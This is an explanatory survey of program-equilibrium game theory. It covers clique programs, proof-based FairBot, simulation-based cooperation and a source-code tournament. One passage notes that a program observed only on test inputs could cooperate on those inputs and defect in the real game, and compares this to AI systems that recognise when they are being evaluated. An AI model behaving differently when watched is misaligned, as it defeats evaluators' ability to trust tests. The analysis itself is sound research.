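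The objection is stronger when applied to the guarantee that the text a program reads is the text the computer runs. Without that guarantee, a player could show the clique program's text but run the always-defect program.

Duclaux and colleagues prove a general result about this problem in a model where each program receives some information about its opponent's program, possibly less than the full text. A player has "undetectable deviations" if, for any program she might submit and any information it might receive, she could substitute a program that looks the same to her opponent but takes whatever action she chooses. If both players have them, the outcomes of program equilibria in which nobody randomises are exactly the base game's Nash equilibria in which nobody randomises. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

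Suppose two programs cooperate without full access to each other's text. Player 1 can replace her program with one that defects but looks the same to player 2's program. Player 2's program receives the same information as before, so it still cooperates, and player 1 gets 3 instead of 2. Full access to the text prevents this because any two different programs then look different.

Partial access to an opponent's program may not be enough to sustain cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues consider a program that can observe only how its opponent behaves on a set of test inputs. A player could submit an opposing program that cooperates on those inputs and defects on all others. Testing deters this only if the player's program can't distinguish the tests from the real game. They note that the same concern arises with AI systems that recognise when someone is evaluating them.

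The model assumes this guarantee and does not explain how players would obtain it. Wärneryd doubts that people could meet the condition in person, because players who reported their own strategies would have reason to lie.

### Are two identical programs one player?

Howard considers the objection that two players with the same program are the same individual, and so are not playing a prisoner's dilemma. If this were right, the clique program would cooperate only because it had no real opponent.

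Howard replies that the two programs could differ in almost every respect. Each could look for the subroutine (a self-contained section of code) that its opponent uses to play the prisoner's dilemma, and cooperate if it matches its own. The programs could even keep different records of earlier games, provided that they did not consult those records when playing this one. Howard compares the shared subroutine to a gene and the programs to twins, who are separate individuals. But his proposal requires a way to tell which subroutine the opponent will actually use, because an opponent could include the right one and never run it.

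He also distinguishes his case from cooperation between relatives. Relatives may cooperate because they share genes, and what matters to a shared gene is the total payoff of the two. If one adds the players' payoffs together, the prisoner's dilemma becomes this game:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |

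Cooperation is now the better action whatever the other player does, so there is no dilemma. Players who submit clique programs keep their separate payoffs, so each would still prefer to get 3 while the other got 0, even though their programs are identical.

Players who submit the same program do not always act the same way. In Theorem 2, all the players submit the same text, but it can select a different action for each of them. In one equilibrium, the two players submit identical programs but receive payoffs of 2.5 and 1.

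Howard's pair of programs, P and Q, is the most direct answer to the objection that cooperation depends on the two programs being one individual. Each recognises the other but not itself, so they cooperate in equilibrium although their texts differ and two copies of P would defect against each other.

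## What goes wrong when cooperation depends on identical text?

Howard's programs P and Q have to match each other's descriptions as exactly as two clique programs have to match each other. This exactness is the main weakness of the construction. Suppose two players both want to cooperate, and each writes the clique program without consulting the other. One types a single space after the semicolon and the other types two:

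```
IF P1 = P2 THEN DO(1, 0); ELSE DO(0, 1)
IF P1 = P2 THEN DO(1, 0);  ELSE DO(0, 1)
```

The two files differ by one character, so P1 = P2 is false in both programs. Both defect, and each player gets 1 instead of 2.

Howard noticed this problem in 1988. Anyone can copy his BASIC program, add spaces to one instruction, and change the DATA line that stores that instruction. The new program recognises its own copies but not the original. If many people do this, the population divides into types that cooperate among themselves and defect against all others, even though the differences between types are tiny. Howard remarked that this is "scarcely unknown in the real world". He thought it was a real problem to find a way for a program to cooperate with a wider range of opponents without being exploited by those that do not recognise it as their own type.

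In his imaginary tournament, clique programs lose points when their spellings differ. If ten identical clique programs play each other once, each scores 9 × 2 = 18. If five use one spelling and five use another, each scores 4 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 13, the same as if the other five were always-defect programs. If all ten spellings differ, each scores 9, the same as in a tournament of ten always-defect programs.

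### What a free choice of spelling costs

In episode 49 of the research podcast AXRP (2026), Oesterheld gives another example of a harmless difference. One player writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect", and the other writes "if the programs are different, defect, else cooperate". In Tennenholtz's language, a player writing the clique program has at least three such choices: whether to write P1 = P2 or P2 = P1, whether to test for equality or difference, and whether to put STOP at the end. These three choices give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 texts, each of which cooperates with its own copy and defects against every other program.

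Suppose there are k equally good texts and each player picks one at random. Whichever text player 1 picks, player 2's text matches it with probability 1/k. Her expected payoff is

(1/k) × 2 + (1 − 1/k) × 1 = 1 + 1/k.

| Number of texts, k | Chance of a match | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 1.125 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1.001 |

Every further choice between two spellings doubles k and halves what the players gain over mutual defection.

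Picking at random is itself an equilibrium in the versions of the model that let players randomise over programs. If player 2 picks each of the k texts with probability 1/k, any one of them earns player 1 exactly 1 + 1/k. Player 2's program always defects against any other text, so submitting one earns player 1 at most 1. Player 1 therefore can't do better than 1 + 1/k, and neither can player 2 if player 1 randomises in the same way. With ten texts, the players can be stuck with 1.1 points each, although both would like to cooperate and neither is making a mistake.

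The players are not firmly stuck, however, because a slight reason to expect one text, such as its appearance in a well-known paper, is enough to make it the better choice. If player 2 submits a particular text with probability q, submitting the same text earns player 1 an average of 1 + q, so her best reply is whichever text he is most likely to submit. For example, if he submits one text with probability 60% and another with probability 40%, the first earns her 1.6 and the second 1.4.

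### Agreeing on a text

The next table shows the players' payoffs if each chooses between two spellings of the clique program, A and B, and an always-defect program.

| | Clique A | Clique B | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clique A | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Clique B | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Always defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Both players submitting A is an equilibrium, and so is both submitting B. The payoffs are the same, so the players have no reason to prefer one over the other. If player 1 submits A and player 2 submits B, either could gain by switching to the other's text, but if both switch, the texts still won't match.

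The definition of a Nash equilibrium doesn't explain how a player who hasn't seen the other's program comes to choose the matching one. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, observe that research on program games has concentrated on Nash equilibria and hasn't studied how players fail to coordinate on one. They use a weaker concept, subjective equilibrium, in which each player's program is the best one given her beliefs about the others, and those beliefs may be wrong. If player 1 expects the other to submit A and player 2 expects B, player 1 submits A and player 2 submits B. Each choice is sensible given the player's beliefs, but the texts don't match, so both get 1.

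DiGiovanni and colleagues focus on a harder case, in which the players want different outcomes. In their example, two people delegate the choice of a meeting time to programs. One prefers the first slot and the other the second, and both get nothing if the programs choose different slots. Each may insist on her preferred slot because she expects the other to give way. Players choosing between two spellings of the clique program don't have this conflict, because neither cares which spelling they use.

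A short conversation would therefore solve the problem. As Oesterheld says in the AXRP interview, one player can name the program she intends to submit and ask the other to submit the same. She has no reason to mislead him, because if he submits the text she named, any other text earns her at most 1. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma she would have a reason, because a player whose promise to cooperate is believed gets 3 by breaking it.

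Oesterheld expects that matching text will be difficult when people write their programs independently, perhaps at different times, and especially when the programs do more than play a prisoner's dilemma. A long program requires thousands of small choices, and its author may not know who the opponent will be. In Kalai and colleagues' real estate example, the buyer and seller avoid this problem because the office keeps printed forms, so neither has to guess the other's wording.

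Mutual defection, unlike the cooperative equilibrium, does not require the players to submit identical programs. If player 1 submits DO(0, 1) and player 2 submits a thousand-line program that always defects, the pair is still an equilibrium, because each program defects regardless of the other program's text. Players who have never heard of each other can therefore arrive at mutual defection.

### Why not compare what the programs do?

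The obvious improvement is to compare behaviour. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge consider a program that cooperates if the opponent's program has the same behaviour as its own. They write … around a text for the function that the text defines, so the condition becomes

HisProgram == MyProgram.

If cooperation required the two programs to define the same function instead of having identical text, extra spaces would no longer matter, because they don't change the function. But the computer would then have to decide whether two texts define the same function, and no method can do this for every pair of texts.

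The obstacle is Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory about properties of what programs compute. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide in every case which programs have it. The theorem applies to "cooperates with every opponent", which is a property of behaviour, but not to "contains the letter P", which is a property of the text and easy to check.

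No test can tell for every program whether it behaves like one that always cooperates, because no test can tell for every program whether it will halt. For any program M, we can write a new program that runs M to the end and then cooperates. The new program behaves exactly like one that always cooperates if M halts, but it never gets as far as cooperating if M runs forever. A test that could tell whether the new program behaves like an unconditional cooperator would therefore also tell whether M halts.

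Testing the two programs on sample inputs doesn't solve the problem either. If their outputs differ on even one input, the programs don't behave identically. But there are infinitely many possible inputs, so two programs could agree on every input tested and still differ on another.

Levine and Szentes (2006) proved in *Can A Turing Player Identify Itself?* that functional equivalence of two Turing machines is undecidable. Block and Levine (2012) conclude in *Codes of Conduct, Private Information, and Repeated Games* that a program has to recognise its opponent from the actual code. They count two programs as the same only if both are written in the same language in exactly the same way.

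These theorems concern languages that can express any program. In Tennenholtz's small language, anyone can determine a program's behaviour in a two-player game by following its branches, since every program reduces to one choice for "same text" and one for "different text". Someone who did this would find all eight spellings of the clique program equivalent. The programs can't do this analysis themselves, because the language only lets them compare whole texts.

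Even a perfect test of whether two programs behave the same way would not get every pair of clique programs to cooperate. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Oesterheld for AXRP, points out that two versions of "if you are equal to me, cooperate" differ in behaviour as well as text. In Howard's model, a program receives only its opponent's text. Version A cooperates when it reads A and defects when it reads B, while version B does the reverse. They give different outputs on the same input, so they are not functionally equivalent. The two versions are equivalent in Tennenholtz's language, because P1 = P2 refers to both texts and each version gives the same answer for any given pair.

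### The program that behaves like the others and is exploited

A program can accept more texts than its own without having to judge behaviour in general. Nakayama lets it recognise a family of programs, made up of an ancestor and its descendants. Adding redundant instructions to the ancestor produces descendants. With two such instructions to choose from, n additions give 2ⁿ versions. All members of the family behave alike, and a program can always decide whether a given text belongs to it. Each member cooperates with any member of the family and defects against everyone else. The ordinary clique program is a family with one member.

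Rice's theorem implies that no such family contains every program that behaves exactly like its members. Let x be a member of one such family. The set of all programs that behave exactly like x is undecidable, but membership of the family is decidable, so the two sets can't be the same. Since the family contains only programs that behave like x, there must be a program z that behaves like x but isn't in the family.

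Since z does whatever x would do, it cooperates with every member of the family. The members check whether z belongs, find that it doesn't, and defect. When z meets its own copy, it does what x would do on meeting z, which is to defect. The payoffs, with player 1's first, are:

| | Player 2 submits x | Player 2 submits z |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 submits x | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |
| Player 1 submits z | 0, 3 | 1, 1 |

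Suppose a player copies Howard's BASIC program but types an extra space in the instruction on line 10 and forgets to change line 190, which stores that instruction. The space doesn't affect how the program runs, and her stored lines still describe the original. If the programs chose actions instead of printing messages, hers would therefore cooperate only with the original. But the original would defect against hers because of the extra space. She would get 0, instead of the 1 she would have got by changing both lines or simply defecting.

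The same mistake can't cause this in Tennenholtz's language, where P1 = P2 compares the texts that the players actually submitted. If one program detects a difference, so does the other. The problem can arise only when a program contains a description of the text it checks for, because that description can be wrong.

Nakayama calls z altruistic, since it cooperates with a family whose members never cooperate with it, and attributes this to the limits of computation. If the members could recognise every program that behaves as they do, z would be one of them. Extending cooperation to members of all such families runs into the same limit, because a program would have to decide whether its opponent recognises some family in this way. That is a question about behaviour, which Rice's theorem makes undecidable.

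### How serious is the weakness?

Oesterheld calls the equilibrium "fragile and unlikely to be realized in practice" in the abstract of the 2018 article. In the 2022 note, Oesterheld calls it brittle and compares the clique program with four more robust designs, one of them from the 2018 article. With suitable settings, those four all cooperate with one another, but the clique program defects against all of them. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer describe equilibria of this kind as "extremely fragile". They argue that if someone from another community wrote a slightly different CliqueBot, the two versions would defect against each other.

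"Fragile" is an informal judgment. By the usual standards of game theory, two clique programs form an unusually firm equilibrium, because a player who changes her text alone is strictly worse off. Oesterheld recalls in the AXRP interview that a game theorist at a conference found it strange that researchers had no formal solution concept for the robustness they wanted. Intuitively, a harmless change should not lead to defection, but it is harder to define which changes are harmless. Oesterheld is unsure, for example, how severely to punish an opponent that cooperates 95 per cent of the time. The clique program needs no such definition because it defects at any difference in the text.

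The clique program detects every defector, but it also punishes players whose programs differ from it only by an extra space. Deterrence alone does not require such strictness. Block and Levine study players who receive an imperfect signal of whether they are following the same rule. In their prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 6, 5, 1 and 0, cooperation is stable if the signal exposes a defector more than one time in five and never raises a false alarm. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a defector whom the opponent detects with probability q earns 3 − 2q on average, so detection half the time is enough to remove the gain from defecting.

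Still, the strict test has practical advantages. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, who set out to replace it, grant that it is simple to define, quick to compute and easy to implement. Block and Levine wrote a version in the Windows command language that relies almost entirely on the system's file-comparison command. The comparison always finishes, in a number of steps proportional to the length of the shorter file, however hard the opponent's program is to understand.

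The clique program is also never exploited. If two players mean to cooperate but their programs don't match, each gets 1 instead of 2, which is no worse than if both had intended to defect. And players don't always have to write the same text independently. Oesterheld notes that it is quite normal for many copies of one program to be in use, and players who take their program from the same source already have identical texts.

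## Can programs with different texts cooperate, and what have tests shown?

Players who write their programs separately need a test that allows harmless differences but still detects a defector. Researchers have tried replacing the "same text" condition with tests based on common ancestry, class membership, proofs, simulations or similarity scores.

### Families of related programs

A clique program could delete all the spaces from both texts before comparing them. It would then cooperate with every program whose text differed from its own only in spacing, and those programs would cooperate with it.

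Nakayama's families of ancestors and descendants are a general version of this idea. Two programs are kin if they have a common ancestor, and three assumptions let a program check whether they are:

- A program can always decide whether one program descends from another.
- A descendant's code number is never smaller than its ancestor's. The common ancestor of programs 500 and 800, if they have one, therefore has a number no higher than 500, so the search for it ends.
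- If two sets of descendants overlap, one contains the other. This gives the programs a family tree, in which any two relatives of the same program are also related to each other.

As with the clique program, cooperation is stable because if one player submits a program from outside the family, the other player's program defects. The family is also evolutionarily stable as a group.

But somebody has to define the family in advance. A rule about spaces does not cover a player who writes "P2 = P1" instead of "P1 = P2", and players who choose different families still defect against each other. Barasz and colleagues similarly object to giving a program a list of acceptable opponents, because all the reasoning about whom to trust then takes place outside the program.

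### Classes of strategies

Wärneryd lets each player observe only which of several classes the opponent's strategy belongs to. With two classes, a strategy consists of an action for each. For example, C/D means "cooperate with class 1 and defect against class 2". Suppose class 1 contains the two strategies that cooperate with class 1, C/C and C/D, and class 2 contains the other two. If player 2 chooses C/D, player 1's options are:

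| Player 1's strategy | Her class | Player 2's action | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| C/C | 1 | Cooperates | 2 |
| C/D | 1 | Cooperates | 2 |
| D/C | 2 | Defects | 1 |
| D/D | 2 | Defects | 1 |

Player 1 cannot get more than 2, so both players choosing C/D is an equilibrium. Player 2 cannot tell whether she has chosen C/D or C/C, but he doesn't need to. Wärneryd concludes that a strategy needs information about what the opponent would do against a cooperator, but does not have to identify its own copies.

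This arrangement also avoids the diagonal argument, because no strategy has to respond separately to every other strategy. There are always more strategies than classes. For example, two classes allow four strategies, and three allow eight.

With enough classes, two players can come as close as they like to any average of the game's outcomes that gives each of them more than the minimax payoff. In Wärneryd's example, one player gets 2 and the other gets 1 if they choose different actions, and both get nothing if they choose the same action. If they randomise independently in the ordinary game, each averages 2/3 in equilibrium. With three classes, they can average 1.5 each.

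Somebody has to assign the strategies to the correct classes, but if the strategies are programs in a general-purpose language, Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can do this correctly for every program.

### Proving that the opponent will cooperate

A program does not need a general procedure if it cooperates only in the cases it can settle. Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express statements about programs.

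FairBot is unexploitable as long as its proof system proves only true statements, because it cooperates only when it has found a proof that its opponent cooperates too. It mistakenly defects against some opponents that would cooperate, because their cooperation cannot be proved.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. This rule seems circular, and it seems consistent with both mutual cooperation and mutual defection. They cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. By Löb's theorem, a proof system that can prove the statement "if X is provable, then X is true" can also prove X.

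Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The argument does not require the two programs to have the same text:

1. Anyone who reads the programs can prove that if A is provable, B is true, because the second FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof of A. Similarly, if B is provable, A is true.
2. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each part. So if "A and B" is provable, A and B are both true.
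3. The proof system can carry out steps 1 and 2 itself. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove "A and B".
4. Both programs find a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

Defection has no corresponding argument, because FairBot does not look for proofs of defection.

Löb's theorem relies on a self-referring sentence, which logicians construct in much the same way as a quine. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, outline the argument for this case. Let Ψ be the sentence "if this sentence is provable, the programs will cooperate". A proof of Ψ would yield a proof that the programs cooperate, and such a proof makes them cooperate. So if Ψ is provable, the programs cooperate. That is what Ψ states, so this reasoning proves Ψ, and the programs cooperate.

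### Limits on the search

No program can search through infinitely many proofs and then report that it found none. Critch and colleagues therefore study a version called DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", which considers only proofs of at most k characters. They prove that two copies cooperate if k is large enough. When they asked about 100 computer science students and academics what would happen, around 95 per cent guessed that the search would fail and both programs would defect. Their usual reason was that the proof would have to contain a proof about a proof, and so on without end.

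They also study the mirror image, CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two copies with a large k defect against each other, even though CUPOD sounds more generous. The argument is the same with cooperation and defection swapped, because each program now defects when it finds a proof that the other will defect.

A pair of DUPOC programs is an equilibrium because no opponent can get a payoff of 3 from a program that never cooperates with a defector. A player can rewrite her program without losing the other's cooperation if the new version's cooperation is still easy enough to prove. FairBot cooperates even with versions of itself written in other programming languages, and with some that use different axioms.

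FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though defecting would earn it 3 instead of 2. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to take the extra point. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and would defect against a program that always defects. FairBot and other PrudentBots meet the second condition, but a program that always cooperates does not, so PrudentBot defects against it.

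The second proof needs a stronger set of axioms. FairBot defects against the always-defect program because its search for a proof of cooperation fails. Proving that the search fails requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, since an inconsistent system can prove anything. Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot adds that assumption as an axiom.

The main practical drawback of these programs is the time they can take to search for a proof. Critch and colleagues describe one that goes through all possible strings in alphabetical order, so each additional character in the proof multiplies the work by the size of the alphabet. They point out that the search order doesn't affect the result. If both programs try the proof of mutual cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. But a proof prepared in advance depends on the details of both programs,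 so players who rely on one have less freedom to write their programs differently.

DUPOC also defects against an opponent whose code is too complicated to analyse within the limit, even if that opponent would have cooperated. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* notes that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network.

### Simulating the opponent

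Running a program is often easier than proving something about it, but two programs that always simulate each other never finish. Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot avoids this problem by cooperating immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program with FairBot's text as input and copies the result.

When two of these programs meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. Each program in the chain has probability ε of stopping it. The probability that the chain is still going after n programs is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. Let L be the expected number of programs in the chain, including the one that starts it. That program always runs, and with probability 1 − ε it starts another chain of the same expected length, so

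L = 1 + (1 − ε)L, which gives L = 1/ε.

The last program in the chain cooperates without simulating anything. Each earlier program copies the action of the next one, so both players' programs cooperate, although neither compares texts.

To see why a player can't gain by submitting something else, suppose her program cooperates with probability p against the ε-grounded program. The ε-grounded program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, her expected payoff is

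1 + 2[ε + (1 − ε)p] − p = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

If ε is below 1/2, this increases with p, so she does best by cooperating for certain, which gets her 2. At exactly 1/2 she gets 2 whatever she does. Oesterheld gives an upper limit of 2/3 instead, because that version uses payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0.

A smaller ε makes the program harder to exploit but lengthens the chain.

| ε | Expected programs in a chain | Always-defect program's payoff against it | Its own payoff in that game |
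|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.02 | 0.99 |

Unlike the clique program and FairBot, this program can therefore cooperate with a defector. Oesterheld compares it to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Here the simulation takes the place of the previous round.

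The next table compares what four programs earn against different opponents. It assumes that the proof searches are long enough and that a rewritten version differs only in harmless details.

| Program | Against its copy | Against a rewritten version | Against always-cooperate | Against always-defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clique | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
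| ε-grounded | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 − ε |

The programs that search for proofs can also cooperate with the one that simulates. If there is a proof that the ε-grounded program cooperates with FairBot, FairBot cooperates. The ε-grounded program then cooperates too, because it either cooperates at once or copies FairBot. Since a proof of its cooperation would guarantee that it cooperates, Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists. PrudentBot needs an adjustment, because the ε-grounded program occasionally cooperates with the always-defect program. Oesterheld's version of PrudentBot requires its opponent to defect against that program with a probability of at least θ, where θ is no more than 1 − ε.

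### What simulation cannot do

Simulation is harder with three players. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, every simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. When ε is below 1/2, that average is more than one, and the simulations can multiply without end.

A program could instead simulate one opponent chosen at random, but then it may be unable to determine whom to punish. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* gives an example in which players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which earns all three players 3 points, or defect, which earns the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can only leave the payoffs alone or move 3 points between players 2 and 3. If both cooperate and player 1 leaves the payoffs alone, everyone gets 6. If player 2 alone defects, player 2 gets 11. The others can reduce this to 5, but only if player 3 also defects and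 player 1 takes 3 points from player 2. If player 1's program simulates player 3 and the result is a defection, the program can't determine whether player 3 defected first or is punishing player 2.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε, and treats the count as the number of earlier rounds in an imaginary repeated game. If the count is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise it simulates every program in each earlier round, giving it the sequence with some of the first numbers removed. The simulated programs always have a smaller count, so the simulations eventually end. Each program can then use the whole imaginary history, including who defected first.

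With shared random numbers, these programs can sustain any feasible payoffs above the minimax level, including averages that require the players to coordinate their actions. Without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation can't sustain all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's text-comparing programs can, and the exact limits are still unknown. This restriction doesn't affect games in which each player's action adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff, whatever the others do. These games include the three-player example and the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

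### Seeing only a similarity score

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, a program receives a number that measures how different the two programs are, rather than its opponent's text. It cooperates if the number is no higher than a threshold. In the paper's main example, the players choose only their thresholds, and each program receives the distance between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each.

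If both players choose a threshold of 1, the distance is zero and the error never exceeds the threshold, so both cooperate. Suppose player 1 lowers her threshold to 0.8 to defect more often. The distance is now 0.2. She cooperates only if her error is at most 0.6, which happens with probability 0.6, and player 2 cooperates with probability 0.8. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, her expected payoff is 1 + 2 × 0.8 − 0.6 = 2, the same as before. With the paper's payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, it falls from 3 to 2.8.

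With the same numbers, two players who both want to cooperate but choose slightly different thresholds of 0.8 and 1 get 2 and 1.4, whereas two clique programs with different spellings get 1 each. The players still need to agree on a threshold, however, because any common threshold between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium, and if both choose 0.5, they cooperate only half the time. Both choosing 0 or less is also an equilibrium, in which they always defect.

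The drawback of this approach is that the players depend on whoever calculates the score. Any outcome that gives each player more than the minimax payoff is an equilibrium under some measure of difference. The proof uses a score of 0 if both players submit the agreed programs and 1 otherwise, which is exact matching again, except that somebody else compares the programs. More natural measures restrict which outcomes can be equilibria. In symmetric games where the actions' effects on payoffs add up, and under some further conditions on the measure, the best equilibrium is unique and gives both players the same payoff.

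The same paper also reports tests of whether machine-learning programs could find such equilibria. The researchers trained two programs in turn, each to score as high as possible against the other. Programs that started from random settings generally ended in mutual defection. When each program was first trained to cooperate with its copies and to respond as profitably as possible to randomly generated opponents, the pairs reached partly cooperative equilibria. Whether training for the highest score led to cooperation therefore depended on where that training started.

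### A tournament with visible source code

In 2013, members of the online forum LessWrong entered 21 programs in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma tournament. Each program played every other program once, could read its opponent's code, and had ten seconds to choose an action. Mennen (2013), in *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, reports that the top three programs, with 39, 38 and 36 points, ignored their opponents' code and acted at random. The winner defected about 80 per cent of the time.

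Much of this was luck. Three programs that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28, although they behaved identically. One reader ran the tournament another 100 times and published the average scores:

| Entry | Original score | Average of 100 further runs | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | 33 | 37.08 | 1 |
| selbram | 34 | 36.15 | 2 |
| Margaret Sy (original winner) | 39 | 34.95 | 3 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT (originally third) | 36 | 32.48 | 6 |
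| rpglover64 (originally second) | 38 | 32.03 | 7 |

The two programs at the top of the new ranking hardly ever cooperated. Quinn's program cooperated only with the three unconditional cooperators and waited nine seconds before defecting against every other program, so an opponent that simulated it twice would run out of time and lose a point. Selbram's program was meant to copy opponents that could reproduce their own text properly, but it found no opponent to cooperate with and defected in every game.

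Exact matching could not produce cooperation in the tournament, because programs did not play against their own copies, each person could enter only once, and the rules forbade entrants to copy each other's code. A clique program would therefore have defected in all 20 of its games, as selbram's program did. Its score might still have differed from selbram's, because some opponents responded to the code they read.

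In the discussion under *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, one entrant says their program tried to recognise itself, and invites future competitors to include the word "LightninRoy" in their code. Checking for a shared word is a looser form of self-recognition, and it has the same weakness as the green beard, because a defector can include the word too.

The tournament is weak evidence about equilibrium, because the entrants submitted their programs once and could not adjust them in response to the others. It is better evidence that the cleverer programs are hard to write. One entrant's program crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that used the command for running code. A commenter thought that the most ambitious entrants had prepared for opponents as elaborate as their own, when most of the programs were very simple.

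### Checking the theory by machine

Programs that search for proofs are usually too slow to run in a tournament, but researchers can prove how these programs would behave. Duclaux and colleagues did this in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI models wrote most of their formalisation, which has about 159,000 lines.

Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD with the same limit k. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout one program turns it into the other, which suggests that they take opposite actions. But Critch and colleagues noted that the proof checker might not treat the two actions alike. Duclaux and colleagues settled the question by specifying a proof system in which exchanging the actions turns every proof into another proof of the same length. In that system, the programs do take opposite actions. Since DUPOC never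 cooperates with a defector, it defects and CUPOD cooperates.

Other outcomes remain open. When DUPOC can predict its opponent's cooperation only by proving that the opponent's own search fails, that proof may be longer than DUPOC's limit. Nobody knows in general how long such proofs must be. The outcomes for two pairs of programs in the main experiment depend on this question, so the analysis covers both possible answers.

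### How much information cooperation needs

The experiment used eight programs and payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. When every program can identify its opponent exactly, the game has three groups of equilibria. In the first, the players always cooperate and get 2 each, and in the second, they always defect and get 0 each. In the third, each player randomises over three programs. The probability that both cooperate is then 11/18, and each player gets 1.5 on average.

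DUPOC is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and both players submit it with a probability of at least 1/9. The simulated populations all ended in full cooperation. DUPOC sometimes replaced every other program, but more often it survived alongside the always-cooperate program and TitForTatBot. These three earn the same against each other, but the always-cooperate program and TitForTatBot can be exploited. No program in the set earns more against a population of DUPOC programs than DUPOC itself does.

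In the next tests, each program received a signal instead of its opponent's text. The signal gave the probability that the opponent was each of the eight programs. A program cooperated if the opponents it would normally cooperate with had a combined probability of at least α, called its caution. Transparency, t, was the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removed, and it was varied from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Some signals were based on how similarly programs behaved, and others on how similar their code was.

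Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency (t) increased. With signals about behaviour and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at t = 0.47. At t = 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. With a caution of 0.5, the threshold for cooperation was 0.14 for signals about behaviour and 0.07 for signals about code. When programs required certainty, they cooperated only at t = 1. Below the threshold, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled through partial cooperation.

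These thresholds come from one small, hand-picked set of programs. Full cooperation still occurred at high transparency under the other answer to the open question about proof lengths, but there was no single threshold. The set did not include the clique program, so the experiment does not measure how exact matching would do against programs that search for proofs.

Cooperation depends on what the signals reveal as well as how much information they carry. In Wärneryd's example, a single yes-or-no signal is enough for full cooperation because it reveals whether the opponent would cooperate with a cooperator. The signals in the experiment were not designed to reveal this, and cautious programs needed many more of them.
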